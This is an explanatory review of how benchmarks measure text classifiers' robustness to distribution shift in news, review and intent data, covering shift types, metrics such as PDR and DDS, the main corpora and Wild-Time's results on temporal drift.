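# Robustness of text classifiers to distribution shift in news, reviews and intent data: how the benchmarks work and where they mislead

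## What does it mean for a text classifier to be robust to a shift?

A text classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns a label from a list. Distribution shift, or shift, is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data people use it on. A classifier is robust to a shift if it still works well despite that difference. Researchers measure robustness with benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled text that they divide so that the test part differs from the training part in a known way.

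Much of this work uses one of three tasks. In topic classification, the text is often a news headline and the label is its subject, such as Politics or Travel. In sentiment classification, the text is a review and the label is the number of stars the reviewer gave. In intent classification, the text is a request to an automated assistant and the label is what the user wants. For example, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) label the request "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" as "transfer" in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*.

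### Two ways to build a classifier

Most benchmark results from 2019 to 2023 concern fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The usual example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Google first trained BERT to predict missing words in ordinary text, which requires no labels. To build a classifier, developers then add a small output layer with one output per category and continue training on labelled examples to minimise the average error. This second stage is fine-tuning, and papers on robustness call the standard version empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The finished network computes a probability for each category and returns the most probable one. Its list of categories is fixed once training ends, so a network fine-tuned on four news topics will assign a cake recipe to one of the four.

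A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, needs no such training. The user writes the possible labels into the prompt along with the text. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, trace this practice to an earlier method in which a model judges, for each candidate topic, whether the text implies a sentence such as "The previous text is about politics". The method then picks the topic whose sentence the model is most confident the text implies. Changing the categories now only requires editing the prompt, but a text that fits none of the listed labels is still a problem. It is also harder to say what counts as a shift for a large language model. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, point out that the training data of many large models are not public,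 so nobody outside the developer can check whether a test set differs from them. They call the shift in such studies "assumed".

### The ordinary test

The standard theory treats each labelled example as a pair (x, y), where x is the text and y its label, and assumes a probability distribution P(x, y) over these pairs. It also assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from this distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). In practice, a researcher shuffles one corpus, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. The test score is a fair estimate of future performance as long as future inputs come from the same distribution.

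Hupkes and colleagues report that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. They also note that over the same period, many studies found that models with excellent scores on random splits did worse on text from another genre or another group of speakers. Random splits can mislead even when nothing in the world has changed. Larson and colleagues had crowd workers write the requests in their dataset, and they put everything a given worker wrote into the same split. A random split would have put similar sentences by one person in both the training and test data, making the two unrealistically alike.

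Once a classifier is in use, the one-distribution assumption usually fails sooner or later. One cause is time. As Costache and colleagues note, journalists began to write about COVID-19 only after the outbreak in December 2019, so a topic classifier trained before then had no examples of it. Another cause is how the training data was collected. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift, describes crowd workers who were asked to write sentences that contradicted a given sentence, and who often did so by adding "not" or "never". Models trained on these sentences learned to associate negation with contradiction, and failed on test sentences where the association did not hold.

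The training data are the source, and the shifted data are the target. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) of texts x and labels y can be written as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y). P(x) is how common each text is, and P(y) is how common each label is. P(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given text, and P(x | y) is how likely each text is for a given label. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changes.

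Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The mix of texts changes, but the correct label for any given text does not. For example, a sentiment classifier may receive reviews of a product launched after it was trained. Hupkes and colleagues consider this the easiest shift to handle without further training, since the rule to be learned has not changed. When both distributions are available, one classical remedy is to weight each training text by its probability in the target distribution divided by its probability in the source distribution.

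In label-prior shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays fixed, so some categories become more common but the distribution of text within each category stays the same. *News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) compares the articles that HuffPost, an American news site, published in 2013 and in 2017. The most common topics were wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013, and politics, world news and entertainment in 2017. A classifier trained on the 2013 articles will tend to favour that year's common topics when a headline is ambiguous. HuffPost is only an approximate case of label-prior shift, because the wording of political headlines also changed.

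In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the correct label for the same text changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. No classifier can label both correctly from those three words alone, so more robust training does not help. The remedy is either to retrain the classifier for the new setting or to add the missing context, such as the product type, to the input. Adding that context turns concept shift into covariate shift or removes the shift.

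Label-set shift is a change in the set of categories between source and target. For example, an assistant with intents for booking flights and checking the weather receives a request to play music. Categories in both source and target are common classes, and categories in only one are private classes. A class private to the target is also an unknown class, since the classifier has no label for it.

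Papers use these names differently. "Label shift" means label-prior shift in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* and concept shift in the taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues, while Costache and colleagues use "class distribution shift" for the arrival of new categories. The shifts also occur together in real corpora. Moving to a new domain, meaning a body of text with its own topics or style, changes P(x) by design and often changes P(y | x) too.

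### Background shift and semantic shift

Work on detecting unfamiliar inputs commonly uses a coarser division. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, assume that any representation of a text splits into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which are independent of it. In a positive review, words like "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features, while the genre and general vocabulary are background features. A background shift is one in which the background features change most. For example, when IMDB movie reviews are replaced by GoodReads book reviews, "movie" becomes "book" but the words of praise stay roughly the same. A semantic shift is one in which the semantic features change most, typically because the input belongs to a category absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives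 a request for meal vouchers.

Roughly, background shift is a covariate shift in style or source, and semantic shift is a label-set shift. But Arora and colleagues also count as semantic a set of IMDB reviews that annotators had minimally edited to reverse their sentiment, although the labels were still positive and negative. Label-prior shift and concept shift don't fit naturally into the scheme. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the clean separation is a simplifying assumption and that both changes often happen at once, so they classify each case by the more prominent one. In news, for example, new events, new vocabulary and new sections of the site all appear within a few years.

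### Staying right and raising the alarm

A classifier should still return the right label for target inputs that belong to the source's categories, and it should flag inputs that belong to unknown classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional Shifts in NLP* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) measures the difficulty of these two tasks separately. The Performance Drop Rate (PDR) is the accuracy lost on shifted inputs, and the Distinction Difficulty Score (DDS) is how hard it is to tell unknown classes from shared ones.

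Two research traditions address different parts of robustness. Domain adaptation tries to preserve accuracy on the new data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in its strict form, tries to flag everything that comes from a different distribution, which can mean rejecting inputs the classifier would have handled correctly. In one experiment by Arora and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, scored 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. The Yelp reviews were clearly OOD, but rejecting them would have discarded mostly correct answers without improving accuracy.

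The opposite failure shows up in the intent data of Larson and colleagues, which includes requests that match none of its 150 intents, called out-of-scope. BERT, fine-tuned with 100 such requests as a 151st category, labelled 96.9% of the in-scope test requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. How to trade off the two accuracies depends on the use. Larson and colleagues regard missing an out-of-scope request as the worse error, because the user gets an answer to a question they didn't ask, whereas wrongly rejecting an in-scope request only produces a message asking the user to try again.

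### The basic metrics

Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the right label, so it gives more weight to common categories. In the HuffPost corpus, Misra counts 35,602 articles under Politics and 1,014 under Education. A classifier that never predicted Education would lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy over the whole corpus.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. Each category has a precision (the share of texts given the label that belong to the category) and a recall (the share of texts in the category that are given the label). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so Education counts as much as Politics, and with 42 categories a classifier that ignores Education can lose up to 2.4 points. Intent studies often score known and unknown intents separately, as in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent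 Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024).

An average over all inputs can also hide a group on which the classifier works badly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. When there are too many small groups for that to be meaningful, researchers report a low percentile of the per-group accuracies instead. In *WILDS*, a suite of ten datasets with natural shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a smaller relative of BERT to predict star ratings on Amazon and tested it on reviewers absent from the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%, well under the 65.4% that chance variation alone would give. Some of that gap may come from the reviewers themselves, since a few people write reviews that reveal little about the stars they gave.

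The usual measure for flagging foreign inputs is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector scores each input for how foreign it looks, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUC is appealing because it doesn't require a cut-off score, although anyone who deploys the detector must choose one.

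Arora and colleagues used AUC to compare two ways of detecting shifted text. One flags a text when the classifier assigns a low probability to its top label. The other flags a text when a language model fitted to the source texts assigns it a low probability. On a semantic shift, with the five largest HuffPost categories as the source and the other 36 as unknown classes, the classifier's probability scored 78.9% and the language model 60.2%. On a background shift, with SST-2 as the source and Yelp reviews as the shifted text, the classifier's probability scored 57.5% and the language model 98.7%. The language model did better on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs, which is solid evidence, but the comparison included only two semantic-shift pairs.

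### The main corpora

A shift benchmark needs a corpus with some field besides the label, such as a date or an author, to divide the texts by. Researchers can choose which field to use as the label. Keung, Lu and colleagues built *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (2020) for predicting stars, but Kim and colleagues used it to predict the type of product, with the stars separating negative reviews from positive ones.

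Several of these corpora are ageing. HuffPost stopped maintaining a full archive after Misra first released the headline dataset in May 2018, so about 200,000 of the headlines predate that month and only about 10,000 follow it. Misra recommends using 2012 to 2017 for studies of change over time. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) still uses the dataset but restricts its analysis to 2012–2018 for the same reason. Amazon no longer hosts the multilingual reviews, but McAuley Lab offers a far larger review dataset that runs to September 2023.

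Yelp's public files link each review to a user, a business and a date, according to a dataset card on Hugging Face. The business records add categories, city and state, which *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (2024) uses as descriptive text. Yelp (2017) reported almost 5 million reviews in the collection.

The intent datasets have aged better, since requests to an assistant date more slowly than news. CLINC-150, the dataset by Larson and colleagues, was still in use in June 2026, when *Agentic Clustering* (2026) kept the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests that some earlier clustering studies had discarded. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues built the MASSIVE dataset (*MASSIVE*, 2022) by having professional translators adapt an English set of assistant requests into 50 other languages, so each request exists in all 51.

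| Corpus | Texts | Usual label | Fields that could define a shift | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost headlines | 210,294 headlines with short summaries, 2012–2022 | 42 news categories | Publication date, author | Misra |
| Multilingual Amazon reviews | 210,000 reviews in each of six languages, 2015–2019 | 1 to 5 stars | Language, product category, product, reviewer | Keung and colleagues |
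| Amazon Reviews 2023 | 571.54 million reviews, 1996–2023 | Star rating | Time of review, product details | McAuley Lab |
| Yelp reviews | Almost 5 million reviews from 12 metropolitan areas (2017 count) | 1 to 5 stars | Date, reviewer, business type, city | Yelp |
| CLINC-150 | 22,500 in-scope and 1,200 out-of-scope requests | 150 intents, plus out-of-scope | Ten broad domains that group the intents | Larson and colleagues |
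| MASSIVE | 19,521 requests in each of 51 languages | 60 intents | Language, 18 broad domains | FitzGerald and colleagues |

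## How is a shift built out of a public corpus?

Researchers who study distribution shift usually split an existing labelled corpus rather than collect new text. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for systems that predict the paths of moving objects, describes this procedure with two functions that apply equally well to text. A characterisation function c gives each example s a description c(s), such as the year in which a headline appeared. A splitting function f then assigns each description to a "seen" set, used for training, or an "unseen" set, used for testing. Researchers can create a different shift by changing c, or move the boundary between the two sets by changing f.

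Using one corpus also limits accidental differences between training and test data. Training on one company's reviews and testing on another's would add differences in length limits and labelling rules to the difference being studied.

### The general recipe

In most text benchmarks, c reads a field that came with the corpus, such as a date, star rating, author, product type or parent category. The WILDS suite splits Amazon reviews by reviewer, and *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a suite of shifts over time, splits HuffPost headlines by year. The choice of field determines what the benchmark can measure. A split by reviewer tests whether a classifier copes with unfamiliar writers, but a split by year may not if the same people wrote in both periods. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, lists chronological splits among the safeguards against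 tests that do not match the conditions of use.

The benchmark's builder then assigns values of the field to the source and the target. Yao and colleagues use headlines from 2012 to 2015 as the source and those from 2016 to 2018 as the target. They train on 35,558 source headlines and hold out another 3,948 from the same years, because a target score means little without an in-distribution score for comparison. A builder could also use a single year as the source. The time gap to each target would then be exact, but there would be far less training data, because only 6,701 of those training headlines are from 2012.

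The next step is to filter the classes. Misra had already removed every category with fewer than 1,000 articles from the HuffPost corpus, but the remaining 42 still include Arts, Arts & Culture, and Culture & Arts as separate categories. Few readers would care if a classifier confused them. Yao and colleagues keep only the 11 categories that occur in every year from 2012 to 2018, which removes label-set shift but not other kinds of shift. This filter drops Politics, the largest category in the corpus, and leaves only 63,907 of roughly 200,000 headlines.

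Papers do not always record these choices accurately. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) uses a HuffPost split but credits it to WILDS, whose ten datasets do not include HuffPost. Anyone comparing HuffPost scores from two papers therefore has to check which years and categories each one used.

The last step is to check that performance falls, because a test set can differ from the training set without being any harder. Larson and Shah (2026) show this with *Splytters*, a software library for splitting datasets, using splits that need no metadata. The software represents each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and an algorithm uses the embeddings to pick the test set. One algorithm clusters the texts, finds those whose label is in the minority in their cluster, and builds the test set around them. The classifier might then have to label a business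 story that reads like a sports story.

Larson and Shah trained a simple linear classifier on 70% of each corpus. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, it scored 89.5% with a random split and lost 33.2 points with the minority-label split. A different algorithm, which maximises a statistical distance between the training and test sets, lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 points on the same corpus. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, one algorithm produced training and test sets so different that a second classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, yet accuracy did not drop. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3, but the sentiment classifier handled short and long sentences about equally well. Yao and colleagues include only datasets that show a large drop, which affects how well their average drop represents text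 in general.

For text, this kind of splitting can change more than the chosen shift, although *ControlledShifts* describes that shift as the only variation between the two sets. When a builder splits HuffPost by year, the news events, the writers and the mix of topics all change together. A builder can hold some of these constant if the corpus records them. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) does so in a German benchmark for authorship verification, the task of deciding whether one person wrote two texts. It uses the same authors across genres, so a change of genre does not bring in new people. When it compares periods, it also limits the time between the two texts in a pair to three years, because its latest period, 2023 to 2025, is only three years long. HuffPost records include the writers' names, so a similar control is possible there.

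### A testbed built from four corpora

Kim and colleagues combine this method with a deliberate difference in categories. They took the idea from computer vision, where *Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Cao and colleagues, 2019) had combined labelling common classes and flagging unknown ones in a single task. Kim and colleagues call the accuracy lost on the common classes the domain gap, and the difficulty caused by unknown classes the category gap.

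A mechanical rule, also borrowed from work on images, creates the category gap. It sorts the class names alphabetically, then makes the first few common to source and target, the next few private to the source, and the rest private to the target. A 3/4/4 split has three common classes, four private to the source and four private to the target. A classifier trained on that source learns seven classes, and the target contains three of them plus four it has never seen.

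The domain gap comes from a different field in each corpus:

| Corpus | Label to predict | Difference between source and target | Common / source-private / target-private classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | News category of a headline | Year: 2012 against each of 2013 to 2017 | 3/4/4 |
| Multilingual Amazon reviews | Type of product | Sentiment: 1–2 stars against 4–5 stars | 11/10/10 |
| MASSIVE | Parent category of a request | Which intents represent each common parent category | 8/5/5 |
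| CLINC-150 | Parent category of a request | Which intents represent each common parent category | 4/3/3 |

For HuffPost, one source year is paired with five target years, which gives five shifts across increasing gaps in time. For Amazon, Kim and colleagues drop three-star reviews as neutral and split the rest by sentiment. A classifier trained on reviews of one sentiment then has to recognise product categories, such as kitchen appliances, in reviews of the other, although praise and complaints use different words.

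MASSIVE and CLINC-150 have no dates or ratings, but they group fine-grained intents into broad parent categories, which Kim and colleagues use as the labels. For each parent category that the source and target share, they put half of the intents in the source and the other half in the target. For example, a classifier might learn an alarm category from requests to set and check alarms, then have to recognise requests to change and cancel them. The unknown classes are whole parent categories that the source lacks. In CLINC-150, the 4/3/3 split consists entirely of the ten parent categories, so it excludes the out-of-scope requests that Larson and colleagues wrote for that corpus.

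### The Performance Drop Rate

Kim and colleagues measure the domain gap by fine-tuning BERT on the source training set. They record its accuracy on held-out source texts, acc_s, and its accuracy on the target, acc_t. The Performance Drop Rate is the loss as a percentage of the source accuracy:

PDR = 100 × (acc_s − acc_t) / acc_s

Kim and colleagues define the target side as the inputs from the shared classes, since the classifier has no correct label for the others. To calculate the PDR, they divide the drop in accuracy by source accuracy, because a given loss matters more when there was less accuracy to begin with. In an invented example, a classifier that scores 80% on the source and 60% on the target has a PDR of 100 × (80 − 60) / 80 = 25. A classifier that scores 50% and 30% also loses 20 points, but its PDR is 40.

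Dividing by the original accuracy can also hide differences in how many errors a shift adds. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 88.2% and a fall from 60% to 54% both give a PDR of 10, but the error rate grows almost sixfold in the first case, from 2% to 11.8%, and only from 40% to 46% in the second. The first shift therefore creates more extra work for someone who corrects the errors by hand.

### The Distinction Difficulty Score

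The category gap has its own score, which uses the same fine-tuned BERT. For each text, BERT computes a vector z that summarises the whole input. Kim and colleagues assume that the source vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes its spread in each direction. They then measure how far each target text lies from this cloud with the Mahalanobis distance:

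d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This is ordinary distance rescaled by the spread of the cloud, so a step in a direction where source texts vary little counts for more. If the method works, texts from unknown classes lie farther out than texts from common classes. The AUC measures how reliably they do, and the Distinction Difficulty Score turns it round so that higher means harder:

DDS = 100 × (1 − AUC)

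Here the AUC runs from 0 to 1. Random scoring gives a DDS of 50, the practical ceiling of the scale. Kim and colleagues report the following PDR and DDS values, and the last column converts each DDS back into an AUC:

| Target | PDR | DDS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost 2013 | 7.87 | 19.67 | 80.33% |
| HuffPost 2014 | 20.69 | 27.79 | 72.21% |
| HuffPost 2015 | 20.47 | 25.71 | 74.29% |
| HuffPost 2016 | 25.00 | 31.19 | 68.81% |
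| HuffPost 2017 | 33.62 | 31.74 | 68.26% |
| CLINC-150 | 11.59 | 13.45 | 86.55% |
| MASSIVE | 36.14 | 23.92 | 76.08% |
| Amazon | 15.45 | 36.04 | 63.96% |

For CLINC-150, the AUC means that a random request from an unknown class lies farther from the source than a random request from a common class about 87 times in 100. For Amazon, this happens only 64 times in 100, which is closer to chance than to reliable detection. One likely reason is that the change in sentiment also moves the common-class reviews away from the source. A review of a familiar kind of product with an unfamiliar sentiment may then lie about as far from the source as a review of a new kind of product.

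The two scores often rank the shifts differently. Amazon has the highest DDS but the third-lowest PDR, and MASSIVE has the highest PDR but the third-lowest DDS. Kim and colleagues therefore sort the eight shifts into four groups: easy (CLINC-150 and HuffPost 2013), moderate (HuffPost 2014 to 2016), hard because of unknown classes (Amazon), and hard because of domain gaps (HuffPost 2017 and MASSIVE).

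The safest comparison in the table is between HuffPost years, because all five are measured against the same source accuracy. BERT kept about 92% of that accuracy on the headlines of 2013 and about 66% on those of 2017. Comparisons between corpora are weaker because Kim and colleagues report the PDR without the two accuracies used to calculate it, so a reader cannot tell whether a high PDR comes from a large loss or a low starting accuracy.

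### How much the alphabet decides

An alphabetical rule prevents anyone from picking flattering classes, but it gives only one arbitrary split. Eleven classes can be divided 3/4/4 in 11,550 ways, and every HuffPost number in the table comes from one of them.

Kim and colleagues do not name the three common HuffPost classes. Their total of 11 classes equals the number of categories in Wild-Time, and if the two lists are the same, alphabetical order would make Black Voices, Business and Comedy the common classes. Crime, Entertainment, Impact and Queer Voices would then be private to the source, and Science, Sports, Tech and Travel would be unknown. The PDR for 2017 would then reflect how headlines changed in only three sections of one website.

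The rule also means that the unknown classes need not be new categories of news. Under the same assumption, HuffPost published Sports headlines throughout the period, and the category would be unknown to the classifier only because the benchmark left it out of the 2012 training data. A category that journalists created later, such as coverage of a new disease, might be easier to spot because its vocabulary is new, or harder because it grew out of an existing section.

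Kim and colleagues tested how much the class split matters by replacing the alphabetical order with three random splits each for CLINC-150 and MASSIVE. They report the results as H-scores. The H-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the common classes and accuracy at flagging unknown ones. The scores for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning, which flags an input as unknown when its top probability is too low, were:

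| Corpus | Alphabetical split | Random split 1 | Random split 2 | Random split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC-150 | 67.82 | 44.59 | 48.08 | 52.25 |
| MASSIVE | 41.79 | 51.68 | 46.68 | 51.56 |

With the alphabetical split, CLINC-150 looks 26 points easier than MASSIVE. With the random splits, the averages are 48.3 and 50.0, so the gap nearly disappears. Variation between training runs is too small to explain this, with standard deviations of about 1 to 6 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that absolute scores change with the split but argue that the relative order of the methods stays consistent. However, the top method was not the same in every split.

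They did not recompute PDR or DDS for the random splits. An H-score combines both kinds of error and depends on a cut-off, so it does not show what those two scores would have been. Still, the H-scores are a strong reason not to read the table as a ranking of corpora. The labels "easy" for CLINC-150 and "hard" for MASSIVE may be largely due to how their category names are spelled.

### What the PDR compares

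PDR has a subtler problem because it compares accuracies over different sets of classes. Source accuracy covers every source class (seven for HuffPost), while target accuracy covers only the three common ones. If the common classes are harder than the source-private ones, PDR will be above zero even if the texts in the common classes have not shifted.

Suppose half of the source test headlines come from common classes, on which the classifier is 70% accurate, and half from source-private classes, on which it is 90% accurate. Its source accuracy is 80%. If the target headlines come from the common classes and are no different from the source ones, it scores 70% again, and the PDR is 100 × (80 − 70) / 80 = 12.5, which is higher than the value in the table for CLINC-150. If the common classes were the easier ones, the same effect would hide a real loss. Computing the source accuracy on the common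 classes alone would fix this without any new training.

Even after this repair, PDR would include any extra difficulty in the later headlines as part of the shift. Headlines from 2017 may be harder to classify than those from 2012 for any model, including one trained on 2017 headlines, and PDR has no such model as a baseline.

### One model and one detector

Both scores depend on the version of BERT used to measure them. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer model for up to 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and used accuracy on source data to decide when to stop early. A larger encoder, or one whose general training included more recent news, could lose less on the same headlines. The table also gives no spread across repeated runs, so the small difference between HuffPost 2014 (20.69) and 2015 (20.47) can't be interpreted.

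DDS depends on the detector as well as the model. In the HuffPost experiment by Arora and colleagues, the AUCs of the two detectors convert to DDS values of 21.1 and 39.8 for the same unknown categories. The choice of detector alone causes this gap of almost 19 points, and the DDS values in the whole table span only about 23 points.

Kim and colleagues' own experiments give another reason to be cautious about DDS. They compared the top probability, a similarity score and a per-class form of the Mahalanobis distance as practical rules for flagging unknown inputs, and the top probability worked best overall. The distance used in DDS may therefore make some category gaps look wider than they would with a better detector. A cautious reader can treat DDS as a measure of difficulty for one particular method, and check that several detectors agree before calling a set of unknown classes hard in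 itself.

### When half a category stands for the whole

MASSIVE has the largest PDR in the table, although its shift involves no passage of time and no new population of users. The drop comes from dividing intents between the training and test data. Kim and colleagues assume that intents under the same parent category share some feature that a classifier can learn from one half and apply to the other. That assumption has to be tested empirically.

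Computer vision has a more careful version of the same design. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) group the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, into broader superclasses. They then randomly split the classes in each superclass between training and test, so a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and be tested on Dalmatians. They could not use WordNet, the database of word meanings that organises ImageNet, as it stood, because it groups some things that look nothing alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which it classes as "coverings". They rebuilt the hierarchy by hand around visual similarity and left out superclasses with too few members.

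They then checked whether people could do the task. Annotators saw source images from two superclasses, sorted into two unnamed groups, and had to place target images in the right group. Their accuracy was only slightly lower on target images than on source images, and for two of the four benchmarks the difference was within the margin of error. Standard image classifiers lost more than 30% in most cases. Because people managed the transfer, these losses are evidence of a weakness in the models.

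Kim and colleagues report no comparable check for intents, and their larger drop is on MASSIVE, where the design is most fragile. MASSIVE has 60 intents under 18 parent categories, a little over three each, so half of a category may be a single intent. A classifier trained only on requests to set an alarm cannot determine whether its label means "alarms" or "setting things". BREEDS always has at least four subclasses per superclass. CLINC-150 averages 15 intents per parent category, which leaves seven or eight on each side, and its PDR is a third as large as that of MASSIVE. But MASSIVE and CLINC-150 differ in other ways too, and the alphabetical split affects both, so it is only a plausible guess that having few intents per category explains the larger drop.

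In the previous section's terms, halving the intents looks like covariate shift, since each request keeps the same correct parent category. But the source may not contain enough information to determine what the category covers. An inexpensive human test could check this. Annotators would read source requests in unnamed groups, then sort the target requests into those groups. If they succeed on a category where BERT fails, BERT has missed a pattern it could have learned from the source. If they also fail, that category's share of the 36.14 comes from how the benchmark divided it.

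## How much accuracy do news classifiers lose as the years pass?

In the Wild-Time suite, a classifier trained on HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2015 scores about nine percentage points lower on headlines from 2016 to 2018 than on unseen headlines from its training years. Researchers have since tried many ways to prevent this loss, but most of it remains.

### Why news dates

New words keep appearing in the news. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) sorted the vocabulary of several dated corpora by how long each word stayed in use. In two collections of tweets, about 60% of the distinct words appeared in only one year. Many of these were probably misspellings or user names, but the rest would include names of people, products and events that can determine a text's topic.

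Words that stay in use can also move between topics. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase from computer security that gradually became more common in machine learning. In American news, Donald Trump's name usually appeared in stories about business or television before 2015 and in stories about politics afterwards. A classifier that learned the old association will keep applying it.

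This kind of ageing also affects language models. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a language model trained once, on news from January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the model trained once had about 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

### The HuffPost task in Wild-Time

The task is to assign each of the 63,907 headlines described earlier to one of 11 categories, using only its text. Yao and colleagues fine-tune DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, on the headlines up to 2015. They train the model for 6,000 steps of 32 headlines each, which is between five and six passes through the training set.

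Their main protocol, Eval-Fix, uses a single cut-off year. If R_t is the accuracy on year t, and T_test is the set of years after the cut-off, the two scores are:

Avg = (1 / |T_test|) × Σ R_t

Worst = min R_t

The sum and the minimum both run over the years in T_test. For HuffPost, Avg is the mean of the accuracies for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Each year has equal weight, so the 3,890 headlines from 2018 count as much as the 11,721 from 2016.

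Yao and colleagues tried every cut-off that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period and kept the one with the largest gap between in-distribution and later accuracy. The published drop for HuffPost is therefore the largest of the candidates, not a typical one, although only about three cut-off years fit that range.

Eval-Stream, the other protocol, imitates a team that updates its classifier every year. After each year t, it tests the current model on the next K years. With R_{t,j} as the accuracy on year j of the model from year t, and T as the set of years whose models it tests, the scores are:

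Avg_stream = (1 / (|T| × K)) × Σ_t Σ_j R_{t,j}

Worst_stream = (1 / |T|) × Σ_t min_j R_{t,j}

Here j runs from t + 1 to t + K, and K is 3 for HuffPost. Only the models from 2012 to 2015 have three later years of test data, so a full rolling test averages 12 accuracies. This average depends less on the choice of one cut-off, but it mixes models trained on very different amounts of data.

### The size of the drop

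Yao and colleagues report these accuracies under Eval-Fix, with standard training. In the paper-title task, DistilBERT assigns each paper on the arXiv preprint server to one of 172 subject categories, using only its title. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Task | Held-out texts from the training years | Later years, average | Worst later year | Points lost, on average | PDR |
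|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost headlines | 79.40% | 70.42% | 68.71% | 8.98 | 11.3 |
| Paper titles | 53.78% | 45.94% | 44.09% | 7.84 | 14.6 |

On HuffPost headlines, the classifier's error rate rises from 20.6% to 29.6%, so someone correcting its output by hand would have over 40% more errors to fix. The next section examines Yao and colleagues' check that the later headlines are not simply harder to classify.

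Accuracy on the paper titles falls by fewer points but by a larger share of its starting value. This task is far larger, with 2,057,952 titles from 2007 to 2022 and a cut-off after 2016. Its dates are also less precise, because Yao and colleagues sort the papers by last update. A 2009 paper revised in 2017 would count as a 2017 paper, which probably makes neighbouring years look more alike than they are.

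Like the HuffPost classifier, the paper-title classifier was trained for only 6,000 steps. At 64 titles per step, training drew 384,000 titles from a set of 1,017,448, less than half of one pass. The in-distribution score of 53.78% is therefore probably well below what DistilBERT can reach.

### Eleven ways of training

Yao and colleagues ran 11 training methods on both text tasks. Some train on all the source years together, while others train on one year at a time, from the earliest to the latest. A "-T" in a name marks a method that the team adapted to dated data by treating overlapping windows of years (two years long for HuffPost) as separate domains.

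| Method | How it differs from standard training | HuffPost, later years | Paper titles, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | Blends pairs of training examples and their labels | 71.18% | 45.12% |
| SWA | Averages the network's weights from several points in training | 70.98% | 44.36% |
| SI | Incremental, and protects weights that mattered for earlier years | 70.46% | 50.21% |
| ERM | Standard training | 70.42% | 45.94% |
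| A-GEM | Incremental, and rehearses stored examples from earlier years | 70.22% | 50.30% |
| IRM-T | Looks for one predictor that suits every period | 70.21% | 35.75% |
| CORAL-T | Makes the internal features of different periods statistically similar | 70.05% | 42.32% |
| LISA | Blends examples that share a label | 69.99% | 47.82% |
| Fine-tuning | Incremental, with no protection of earlier learning | 69.59% | 50.31% |
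| GroupDRO-T | Minimises error on the worst period | 69.53% | 39.06% |
| EWC | Incremental, and penalises changes to important weights | 69.42% | 50.40% |

On HuffPost, less than two points separate the best method from the worst. Standard training varied with a standard deviation of 1.15 points over three runs, so the order of the methods means little. The order also changes easily. IRM adapted to time came sixth, but IRM without that adaptation scored 71.69%, higher than anything in the table. Mixup, the best method in the table, recovered less than a tenth of the nine-point gap.

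The methods differ much more on the paper titles. All four incremental methods beat standard training by more than four points, and IRM-T scored ten points below it. Yao and colleagues attribute the incremental methods' advantage to the gradual change in this corpus, since incremental training gives more weight to the latest years, which most resemble the test years. Brief training may explain the advantage equally well, because a later study that trained for longer found almost none.

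### Does the loss grow every year?

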